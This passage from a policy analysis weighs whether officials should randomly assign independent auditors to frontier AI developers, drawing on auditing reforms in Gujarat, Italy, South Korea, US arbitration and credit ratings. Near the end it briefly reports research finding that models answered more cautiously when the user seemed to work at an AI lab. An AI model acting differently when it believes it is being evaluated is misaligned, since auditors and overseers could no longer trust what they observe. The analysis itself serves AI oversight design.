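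A fixed fee is harder to copy for AI audits. A review of one disputed operation has a manageable file and a 45-day deadline, whereas an AI audit may grow when the auditor finds something odd. If the auditor gets a flat fee, each extra day spent on a suspicious finding costs it money. An official could instead set hourly rates and a minimum number of hours, and approve more hours when the auditor gave a reason. A common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could cover the fees. Someone would still have to challenge inflated bills, as insurance commissioners do in Iowa.

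The ban on contingent pay is the easiest rule to transfer. The Illinois act and the lower tier of the FRONTIER Act already contain it. Assignment makes the ban more effective because the audited company can no longer offer its most valuable reward, the next audit. The ban would also have to cover payments in kind, such as generous free use of the developer's models for the auditor's other research.

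The developer should be able to object to an auditor because of a real conflict of interest, but not just because it expects an unfavorable report. In the five-reviewer example, one unexplained rejection reduced strictness from 0.40 to 0.325. Security is likely to be the most tempting excuse, since an auditor may see material that a foreign government would like to steal. That concern is legitimate, and the licensing authority should address it before a firm joins the list. The bill would already let a developer impose reasonable security measures on its IVO after the draw.

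Publishing assignments has limited value because there would be so few of them. If auditors are drawn at random from a pool of five, a given developer has a one in 25 chance of drawing the most lenient one twice in a row. With five developers, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is nearly one in five, so outsiders who saw such a result couldn't tell whether an official had rigged the draw.

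The official could publish the eligible pool and the reasons for each exclusion, then use the winning numbers of a later public lottery to pick the auditor. Anyone could then check the method by repeating the calculation.

### The version modelled on employers' plans

A second hypothetical design follows the ERISA route. Each developer would contract with three licensed auditors and rotate its six-monthly reports among them, so each auditor would report every 18 months. No official would assign the auditors. Developers could start immediately, and the arrangement would fit easily within a law that requires them to hire an auditor.

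Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the three, so it can build a lenient pool just as an employer's plan can.

Still, rotation is worth more here than in health appeals, where each case normally gets one reviewer. Different auditors would examine the same AI developer over time, so one might find what another had missed. For the same five auditors, the table shows the chance that someone finds a serious deficiency that lasts three years. It assumes that an auditor who misses the deficiency once keeps missing it.

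| Arrangement | Auditors' misses are unrelated | Auditors share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Developer picks one auditor | 20% | 20% |
| Random draw of one auditor | 40% | 40% |
| Random draw of one, plus a second for one report | 65% | 50% |
| Developer picks three and rotates them | 66% | 40% |
| Random draw of three, in rotation | 79% | 55% |

In the first column, the problem goes unfound only if all three of the developer's auditors miss it, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), or about 66%. In the second column, a stricter auditor finds everything a more lenient one finds, so the chance depends only on the strictest of the three.

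The ERISA version does surprisingly well in the first column. Its three lenient auditors with different methods slightly outperform the main hypothetical design, which uses a random draw and one extra report. But a developer that can choose its auditors can also choose three with similar methods, in which case the second column is more realistic. Drawing three auditors at random and rotating them does best in both columns, but this would require three firms to learn each company, and none would stay with a company long enough to follow it closely.

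A regulator could partly fix the ERISA version by requiring each contract to last several years and filling any vacancy by random draw. The developer would still choose its first pool of auditors, but it couldn't gradually drop the stricter ones.

### Who would play the commissioner's part

Under the FRONTIER Act, the natural candidate to assign auditors is the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would already license the IVOs. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill doesn't require Senate approval. A bad assignment by the Under Secretary could leave one of the world's most powerful AI companies with a friendly or hostile auditor for three years, while a bad assignment by a state insurance commissioner affects one patient at a time.

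Splitting the job would reduce that risk. The federal standards for health appeals already let either the state or an independent body make the assignments. For AI, the Under Secretary could decide who belonged on the list, with advice from the expert panels the bill would create for licensing. A separate office with no discretion could then run the draw. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent the IVOs are, so it could also check the records of exclusions and objections.

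Drawing an auditor is a clerical task, and Illinois's insurance department already uses a computer to assign medical reviewers. The difficult decisions come before the draw, when someone has to judge whether a former OpenAI engineer can audit OpenAI, or whether a firm is secure enough to handle a competitor's secrets. An industry fund run by a nonprofit might attract better technical staff for those decisions than a state department could. But Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the developers, get the fund started, so the nonprofit's board would need protection from the companies that paid for it.

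### Could the FRONTIER Act support an assignment rule?

The U.S. House bill has no provision on assignment. Under the bill, a very large developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO, and this duty takes effect after the first licence goes to an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". Both phrases are ordinary language for a contract between two willing parties. The bill also requires yearly reports on obstacles to a "competitive and robust IVO market", which suggests that its drafters expected IVOs to compete for clients.

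But the word "retain" doesn't strictly determine who chooses the IVO, so a developer could retain and pay one that an official had named. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules that ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry, and could add any other rules "reasonably necessary" to administer the licensing system. An assignment rule would probably stand the best chance if it regulated the IVOs. For example, a licence could forbid an IVO to accept any engagement that hadn't come through the official draw. The developer would still retain an IVO, but only the one drawn could accept.

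A developer would have a good case against such a rule in court. It could argue that administering a market is different from abolishing the client's choice of auditor, and that Congress would have said so if it had wanted such an important change. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency that enforces it, so the Under Secretary's reading would carry limited weight. The broad rulemaking power covers only the IVO system, so it also wouldn't support assigning auditors for the lower-tier audits of large developers.

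More modest rules would be safer. The Under Secretary could limit how many years an IVO may serve the same developer, or require an explanation when a developer replaces its IVO. Both rules look like ordinary protections of independence, and they would still let the developer choose its first IVO.

Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a developer to retain "the IVO that the Under Secretary assigns". The next Congress will probably provide another chance to do so. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

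### Would states still be free to assign auditors?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing for catastrophic risk. The ban would very likely cover a state law that required developers to accept an assigned auditor.

Illinois might defend an assignment rule as a small change to an audit it already requires. The word "new" gives that defense some support, since Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act before the federal bill was introduced. But even if the existing audit duty survived, a later amendment that took away the developer's choice of auditor would look new. The state could also argue that assignment affects only the audit's procedure and not its substance, but that seems weak when the auditor's identity can change the result so much.

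A state might do better by regulating auditors, because the ban protects only developers. It could license audit firms and forbid them to take work that the state had not assigned by random draw. Developers would object that this controlled their audits indirectly, and they could also hire firms that the state cannot regulate.

The bill's exception for state purchasing is more promising. States could still make laws about "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments", so a state could buy models only from developers that had accepted an auditor it assigned. As with ERISA in health insurance, the state's reach would be partial, because a developer willing to forgo the state's business could refuse the auditor.

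Anthropic's framework would leave states more room. It supports overriding state law only if Congress first passes a rigorous federal system, and only for functions that Congress has expressly taken over. Its examples of such functions include evaluator licensing, though, and a court might treat assignment as part of licensing. Amodei says a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states "free to go further in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If Congress wrote the law that way, and auditing was one of those areas, a state could keep the federal audit and add its own draw. Until Congress passes a clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could add a draw by amending its statute before the first audits fall due in 2028.

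## What happened in other fields when auditors were assigned

In the worked examples so far, each auditor was equally strict whether the client chose it or it was assigned. If auditors go easier on clients who can rehire them, assignment should help more than the examples suggest, because the same firm would become stricter. Assignment could also help less if auditors skimp on work that nobody checks.

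The evidence on this comes from factories, town halls, listed companies and stockbrokers.

### Gujarat: four changes at once

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Stein and colleagues cite it on the importance of independence in auditing.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire and pay an outside auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. On paper, this created a market of licensed auditors, with safeguards resembling those in the FRONTIER Act. The regulator certified each private audit team and reconsidered the certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate if it filed inaccurate reports.

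Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that chose their own auditor reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

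All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for honest work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings.
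- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too. This gave the researchers a measure of the truth that didn't depend on the reviewer, which nobody studying health insurance appeals has had.

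The auditors that plants had hired themselves were very unreliable. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, cut back. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

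In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. So at least in Gujarat, an auditor's strictness depended on the terms of the job. (When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' readings with the engineers', the estimate pointed the same way but was too imprecise to settle the matter.)

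Not all of this can be credited to random assignment, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package, and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor who earns less than the cost of sampling still has a reason to invent the numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, repeat readings give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency brings in work. And if auditors are paid more but nobody checks their readings, a plant can still make a private arrangement with its auditor.

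Some evidence hints at the effects of separate parts of the new rules. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under these rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the bonus began at all of these plants at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. The engineers' visits may also have had their own effect. After engineers re-checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at plants that still chose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence about the visits tentative.

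A simpler reason the results might not carry over to AI is that an engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but nobody can re-measure whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. An auditor could repeat some narrower tests, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack.

### Italy: the draw with little else changed

Italy's reform of municipal auditing comes closer to testing the effect of selection alone. Professional accountants must audit each municipality's budget, one in a small municipality and three in a larger one. They serve three-year terms, and they also advise on the budget and check how well the municipality collects its taxes. Until the reform, the mayor effectively chose them through a council majority and could reappoint them for a second term.

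In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a lottery. A computer at the local office of the Interior Ministry draws three names for each post. The municipality must appoint the first and can move to the second only if the first refuses or is ineligible. The auditor's duties stayed the same, as did the pay rules, which left the mayor little room to vary the fee.

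The first draws took place in December 2012, but each municipality switched only when its current auditor's term ended, which could be any time up to 2015. Mayors couldn't change that date, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare municipalities that had switched with similar ones that were still waiting, using budgets from 5,603 municipalities between 2007 and 2015.

The draw broke up some cosy arrangements:

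| | Mayor chose | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reappointed for a second term | 57% | 1% |
| Auditor lived in the municipality | about 31% | about 1% |
| Auditor shared a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

Municipal finances then improved. The average municipality's net surplus rose by about €16 a person, or 8%, and its debt repayments by a similar percentage. Municipalities collected over 20% more property tax and didn't cut spending. They apparently did this by identifying more taxable property, since tax rates don't explain the rise.

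It is less clear why the draw helped. Part of the effect came from accountants who hadn't audited a municipality before. The lottery brought almost 14,000 of them onto the list, and in small municipalities the improvement came largely from places that drew one. But newcomers don't explain the whole effect, because finances also improved in larger municipalities, which could draw only experienced municipal auditors. The effect was concentrated where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. It was also stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and so could still have hoped for reappointment.

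However, a lottery can assign an auditor who knows less. A newer summary of the same research by Vannutelli reports larger gains where the old system had carried the greatest risk of a captured auditor, and also where the new auditor had more expertise. The second finding partly supports the case for letting AI developers choose an auditor that understands their systems. An official could address much of the concern about expertise by drawing only from qualified firms, as Italy does for its larger municipalities.

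But a second study of the same reform, *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020), found that municipalities' reported finances got worse after the draw. Surpluses fell and more municipalities showed signs of financial distress, though the burden of interest payments didn't change. Barone and colleagues think the old auditors had been letting municipalities hide their problems and the new ones put a stop to this.

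To test this, they looked for signs of made-up figures. In many sets of genuine financial figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Invented numbers tend not to follow it. Across Italy as a whole, the draw made no difference to how well municipal accounts fitted the pattern, but in central and southern Italy the fit improved, as it would if the accounts had become more honest.

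Either result would support assigning auditors, but the two are hard to combine. A strict auditor could lower the reported surplus by correcting false accounts, or raise it by making the municipality collect its taxes. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, because Vannutelli leaves out government transfers and interest payments, while Barone and colleagues count all revenue and spending. Barone and colleagues also include some municipalities from regions outside the reform in their comparison group. Vannutelli excludes those regions because they set their own budget rules, which seems to make the comparison cleaner.

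Neither study could check an auditor's report against the truth, which the engineers in Gujarat did. Together the studies give fairly strong evidence that the draw changed either how municipalities were run or how they kept their accounts, but weaker evidence about which of the two it changed.

In December 2019, large municipalities won back the power to appoint the head of their audit boards, but the other members still came from the draw.

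### South Korea: the regulator names the auditor, but the company pays

South Korea assigns auditors to listed companies, but only part of the time. Under a law that took effect in November 2018, a company chooses its own auditor for six years, and then a government commission names one for the next three. FSC (2024), a statement from the Financial Services Commission, which oversees the system, says the law had broad support as a way to make auditors more independent.

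Under this cautious design, a company keeps its own auditor most of the time, but that auditor knows another will eventually take over the books. The first companies in the rotation had assigned auditors from 2020 to 2022. Korea also assigns auditors to companies it considers risky, such as those with three straight years of operating losses. Across both groups, about half of listed companies had an assigned auditor at one point, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

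The company still pays its assigned auditor, and audit fees rose sharply. The average fee for a listed company went from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to a survey in Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment* reports that one company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million in a single year.

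The same reform set standard audit hours, so assignment can't account for all of the increase in fees, and some of the extra money may have bought more careful work. But a company that can't change its auditor has little power to negotiate the fee. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in Gujarat, where the fixed fee stopped an assigned auditor from charging whatever the plant would pay.

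The evidence on quality is mixed. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* examined earnings smoothing, in which a company shifts profits between years to make them look steady, and found that assigning auditors was associated with better reporting. A Korean-language paper, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, compared companies with and without assigned auditors before and after the rule began, and also found that assignment improved audits.

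Researchers often treat a fall in discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates, as a sign of better auditing. Companies quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* disputed this, saying that assigned auditors may simply be rejecting all but the most conventional accounting treatments.

That is a fair objection, and it would apply to AI audits too. An auditor with no client to please may report more real deficiencies and raise more false alarms. The Korean measures can't distinguish between them, because nobody knows what the correct accounts would have been. The Korean business newspaper 이데일리 (Edaily), in *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026), reports that other research has failed to confirm any improvement in quality.

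The government has been loosening the rule. In 2024 the FSC planned to exempt companies with excellent internal auditing from it, on the ground that they didn't need it. The FSC later settled for letting them postpone compliance by three years, Asia Business Daily reported. It granted the first three postponements in September 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*). In July 2026 the FSC proposed letting mid-sized audit firms with good records audit large listed companies, according to Asia Business Daily. From 2027 it will review the whole scheme from scratch.

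Officials worry that audit firms will go back to winning work with very low bids once companies can choose their auditors again. If they do, assigning auditors for three years in every nine may not change the market much in the other six.

Korea has also done little checking of the kind Gujarat used. 이 (2026) reported in *'회계부정'에 칼 뺀 금감원, 상장사 심사·감리 주기 단축한다* that the financial supervisor has been reviewing each listed company's accounts about once every 20 years and now plans to do so more often. At the 20-year rate, if reviews are spread evenly, a company has about a 15% chance of being reviewed during a three-year assignment.

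### American stockbrokers: choosing from a random list

An official could draw several names at random and let the parties narrow them down. This looks like a reasonable compromise, and it is already used in disputes between American investors and their stockbrokers. These investors usually can't sue and must go to arbitration. The industry's own regulator, FINRA, sends both sides the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side may strike some of the names.

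*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied two decades of these cases. An earlier version by Egan and colleagues covered roughly 9,000 of them and found that some arbitrators consistently favour the industry more than others do. Brokerage firms know which arbitrators these are. The average firm in the study had been through 81 other arbitrations, while most customers will only ever have one. Brokerages keep "strike lists" of arbitrators who tend to side with customers, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

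Using a model fitted to the cases, Egan and colleagues estimated that customers would win $60,000 more on average if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator. About 40% of that gap, or $24,000, comes from the makeup of the arbitrator pool. Arbitrators are paid only when the parties pick them, so they compete to be acceptable, and the brokerage is more likely than the customer to notice their record. This shifts the whole pool towards the industry, so even a customer who knew every arbitrator's history would be at a disadvantage.

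These figures come from a simulation, since FINRA hasn't run the system without strikes. Higher awards aren't necessarily more accurate. But when both sides get the same list of arbitrators, the side that knows more about them clearly has more power.

The five auditors from the earlier examples, with strictness of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, show how this could work for AI. Suppose an official draws three of the five at random, and the developer knows how strict each one is:

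| What happens to the three names | Expected strictness |
|---|---|
| The official picks one of them at random | 0.40 |
| The developer and an informed opponent each strike one | 0.40 |
| The developer strikes one, then an uninformed opponent strikes another blindly | 0.325 |
| The developer picks the one it wants | 0.25 |

In the last row, six of the ten possible lists of three include the most lenient auditor, whose value is 0.2. The lowest value is 0.3 in three lists and 0.4 in one, so the average is (6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Free choice among all five gives 0.20, so letting the developer pick from a random list loses three-quarters of what a random draw would gain.

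Letting a developer strike names from a list of auditors is safe only if someone equally well informed strikes names for the other side. An AI audit has no opposing party, as a No Surprises Act dispute does, so the law would have to create an official or public representative to do this. As long as developers can strike names, auditors also have a reason to build a reputation that developers like.

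Choosing from drawn names has a precedent. Vannutelli notes that Friuli Venezia Giulia, an Italian region outside the national reform, adopted a draw in 2016 but lets municipalities choose among the names drawn.

### Credit ratings: a duty without a deadline

The United States nearly adopted assignment for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to be repaid. The company selling a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many bonds backed by risky mortgages.

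In May 2010 the Senate passed Senator Al Franken's plan, known as the Franken amendment, to have a board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) assign the credit rating agency that would first rate each structured finance product. These products are bonds built from pools of loans or other assets. The final Dodd-Frank Act, signed two months later, turned the plan into section 939F, which told the SEC to study the question first.

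Section 939F achieved less than its wording suggested. It made assignment the default, since the SEC was to put the Senate's system in place "unless the Commission determines that an alternative system would better serve the public interest" (U.S. Code, 2010). But the law set a deadline only for the study, 24 months according to JD Supra, and left the SEC to judge whether a rule was necessary or appropriate.

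The report came out in December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it set out three options: assign the agencies, strengthen an existing rule on sharing information, or change how agencies are paid. It made no definitive recommendation among them, according to a summary from the Center for Financial Stability, but it did recommend a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss them. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 and never wrote the assignment rule.

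Opponents, including the large agencies, had two main objections. Investors might assume the government had approved an assigned rating and stop doing their own research. And an agency that was sure of its share of the work would have less reason to do it well.

The first would be a problem for AI, because a developer could advertise that a government-assigned auditor had passed its model. The second has some support from Washington state's health insurance appeals, where outliers kept getting cases. But this supports checking the auditors more than it supports letting their clients choose them.

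The information-sharing option was a way to check the hired agency's rating. The existing rule lets other agencies see the data that a bond's seller gives the agency it hired, so that they can publish their own ratings. For AI, this would mean giving a second auditor the first one's evidence, which would cost less than a whole new audit but raise more confidentiality problems.

Congress had already turned down a milder reform of company audits. Duflo and colleagues recall that after the Enron scandal, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but lawmakers left this out of the 2002 law. Organisations that lose the choice of auditor tend to push back, as Italy's large cities and Korea's companies did after their rules took effect. In the American case, they had a good chance to push back before any rule took effect. An AI law that told the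 Under Secretary to study assignment and then act "as appropriate" could easily fail in the same way.

### Selection, payment and checking, taken separately

The three reforms that governments or researchers actually tried differ in which parts of the old arrangement they changed:

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Researchers, by random draw | A central fund, at a fixed rate with a later accuracy bonus | Engineers, who repeat a fifth of readings |
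| Italy | Interior Ministry, by random draw | The municipality, under unchanged pay rules | A national audit court, as before |
| South Korea | The regulator, for three years in nine | The company | The regulator, about once in 20 years |

Italy provides the best evidence on the effect of selection, since auditors' pay and duties barely changed there. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client probably changes what auditors do, even if the client still pays. But a random draw also makes reappointment very unlikely, and Vannutelli's results suggest that the hope of reappointment was part of the problem.

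A law could ban reappointment and still let the developer choose its auditor. Gujarat's old system came close to this by limiting auditors to three years at a plant, and it failed badly. Auditors could still win work from other plants by gaining a reputation for leniency. Such a reputation would spread quickly among the few frontier developers.

None of these cases shows what happens when only the payer changes. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. But companies that pay for ratings usually choose the agency too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of paying the agency from the effect of choosing it.

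The size of the fee seems to matter more than who pays it. Gujarat's auditors had been charging too little to do the job, and some of Korea's seem to have charged as much as they could get from clients that could not switch auditors. Official rates, like those in the hypothetical AI design, would guard against both problems if someone set them at a sensible level.

Checking has the most direct evidence, but all of it comes from Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act's ad hoc assessments would be the closest equivalent to the engineers' visits, especially if they were unannounced.

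In one tentative result, re-checked auditors improved even at plants that still chose their own auditors. This gives some encouragement to supporters of the licensed market, who might hope that such checks would be enough and that developers could go on choosing their regular auditors. But the researchers who found it expected checks to be weak wherever auditors can still win their next client by being lenient.

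## Whether there are enough auditors to assign

An official randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would start with a handful of organisations. The researchers in Gujarat had 34 audit firms for a few hundred plants, and Italy's lottery brought almost 14,000 new accountants onto its list. No AI evaluator holds a federal licence, because the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed, so any count of the pool is partly a guess about which of today's evaluators would apply and qualify.

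### A few hundred people, many of them civil servants

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that "only a few hundred full-time employees" specialised in assessing the safety of frontier AI. They counted roughly 21 to 50 people at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and more than 100 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, for a total of about 136 to 170. More than half of these people work for the British government, so American officials could not assign them.

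Nobody seems to have published a newer headcount, but more organisations are now doing the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators, and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. The pool of auditors could grow quickly if a large consultancy's staff can do what METR's do, but it is far from certain that they can.

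The work also needs many people. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that six METR staff were due to get access like an employee's in October. If METR is still about the size it was in January, that is between an eighth and a quarter of its staff, or a little more. Teams of that size at five developers would take 30 people. METR also has pre-release tests to run, and in September it testified to the Senate on AI agent incidents.

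Some legislators want more auditing than the FRONTIER Act would require. A Massachusetts bill, still in conference in November, would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask", but not an insurmountable one.

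These organisations aren't interchangeable either. Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive people, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internals. An IRO can call on clinicians from many specialties, so most IROs can take most cases. But if a lottery assigned SecureBio alone to audit a whole company, it would probably examine the biological risks very well and the protection of the model weights much less thoroughly. The lottery would then determine which risks were examined properly, as well as how strict the auditor was.

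Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because auditors can't assess a role they don't understand (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A nonprofit with 20 staff would struggle to meet that standard alone.

### Ties that take auditors off the list

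Many of the people who best understand frontier AI own part of a company that builds it. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with direct shares in a developer from leading its audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them. They fear that excluding every shareholder could leave too few auditors. Even their rule for leaders gets complicated, because an auditor may own shares in a developer indirectly, through an index fund.

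A conflict-of-interest screen that also covers ties to a developer's rivals, as the one in the hypothetical design does, makes the shortage worse. A former Anthropic engineer who still holds Anthropic shares has a reason to go easy on Anthropic and to be hard on rivals such as OpenAI. That one shareholding could therefore disqualify the engineer from auditing any of the five developers.

Past jobs and family ties can also create conflicts of interest. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That answers the complaint about the investigation, but an official running a draw for OpenAI's next auditor would still have to decide whether the marriage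 excluded only the investigator or all of METR.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to recuse itself. Gyges writes as a harsh critic, and accountants' rules developed in a much larger profession, but they still give some idea of how many specialists a conventional conflict screen might remove.

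The big outside firms have fewer personal ties to the developers but do more business with them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anyone screening auditors for conflicts would have to decide whether that contract is ordinary auditing or a tie that rules Accenture out of the next draw. Grants raise a similar problem, because an evaluator funded by the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund could have a tie to several developers at once.

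Anthropic thinks its evaluators should be independent of it operationally as well as financially. A strict reading would exclude any group that relies on Anthropic's goodwill for the access its research needs, which may be most of the specialists. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026)). A legal right of access would remove much of this conflict of interest, so the conflict is a poor reason to exclude anyone permanently.

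### Six auditors, one draw

These exclusions add up quickly, as a hypothetical draw shows. Six licensed firms have strictness of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and an official needs to assign one of them to lead one developer's audit. The official applies each exclusion in good faith.

| Exclusion | Firms left | Developer's chance of guessing the result | Expected strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
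| None yet | 6 | 17% | 0.45 |
| The founders of the 0.6 firm own shares in the developer | 5 | 20% | 0.42 |
| The 0.5 firm sells the developer consulting | 4 | 25% | 0.40 |
| The 0.3 firm covers only biology | 3 | 33% | 0.43 |
| The head of the 0.7 firm is married to one of the developer's directors | 2 | 50% | 0.30 |
| The 0.4 firm has no free staff | 1 | 100% | 0.20 |

The developer ends up with the auditor it would have chosen, even though nobody has cheated. If the married director's spouse had run the 0.2 firm instead of the 0.7 firm, the developer would have got the strictest of the six auditors. In both cases, the conflict rules determine which auditor is assigned, and the lottery has no effect.

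That example has an unlucky number of exclusions. Suppose instead that each firm has an even chance of being unavailable to a given developer, for whatever reason. With six firms, the developer would have one eligible auditor or none about 11% of the time. With five developers, there's a 44% chance that at least one of them would be in that position. With 17 firms, the number on Indiana's list of IROs, the chance for a single developer falls from 11% to about one in 7,300.

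This calculation treats the exclusions as unrelated, which is too simple. It also ignores that several developers would draw from the same six firms. If each firm could lead only one audit at a time, the last developer to draw would have at most two firms to choose from, even without conflicts.

A law could at least make a shortage of eligible auditors visible by setting a minimum pool. If fewer than three eligible firms remained, the official would have to appoint one openly and publish the reasons, instead of holding a random draw when the result is already known. In some cases the official might sensibly waive a minor conflict of interest, such as a disclosed friendship, because it may do less harm than appointing an auditor that can't examine half the company.

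### An appeal is a smaller job than an audit

Even with a bigger pool of auditors, random assignment would matter less for audits than it does for appeals, because appeal reviewers all answer much the same question.

| | Health insurance appeal | Frontier AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Must the plan pay for this treatment? | What could go wrong at this company, and has it done enough about it? |
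| Evidence | A file from the insurer, plus whatever the patient adds | Models, computer systems, records and staff |
| Standard | The plan's terms and medical evidence | No generally accepted criteria |
| Time | Up to 45 days | Weeks for a light audit, months for a thorough one |
| Opposing party | The patient, often with a doctor's help | None |
| Answer | Uphold or overturn | A reasoned report |

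A developer's auditor must first work out which problems to investigate, and documents alone may not help much. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving it none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Two firms that interview different engineers could therefore investigate different problems.

Auditors also examine something that keeps changing. Every reviewer sees the same scan of Dana's spine, but an AI model can answer the same question differently depending on its version, its settings or chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains. Transluce also found that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user seems to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab.

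AI audits also lack an opposing party, which matters at least as much. Dana and her surgeon can fill gaps in the insurer's file, but in an AI audit the developer supplies nearly all the evidence, and nobody else is in a position to notice what is missing. As a partial substitute, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, though this only works if the auditor knows there is something to ask for.

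An audit doesn't usually end in a win or a loss either. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. The claim could still be true, so someone compiling statistics would have to decide whether to count METR's verdict as adverse.

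### Ten audits a year

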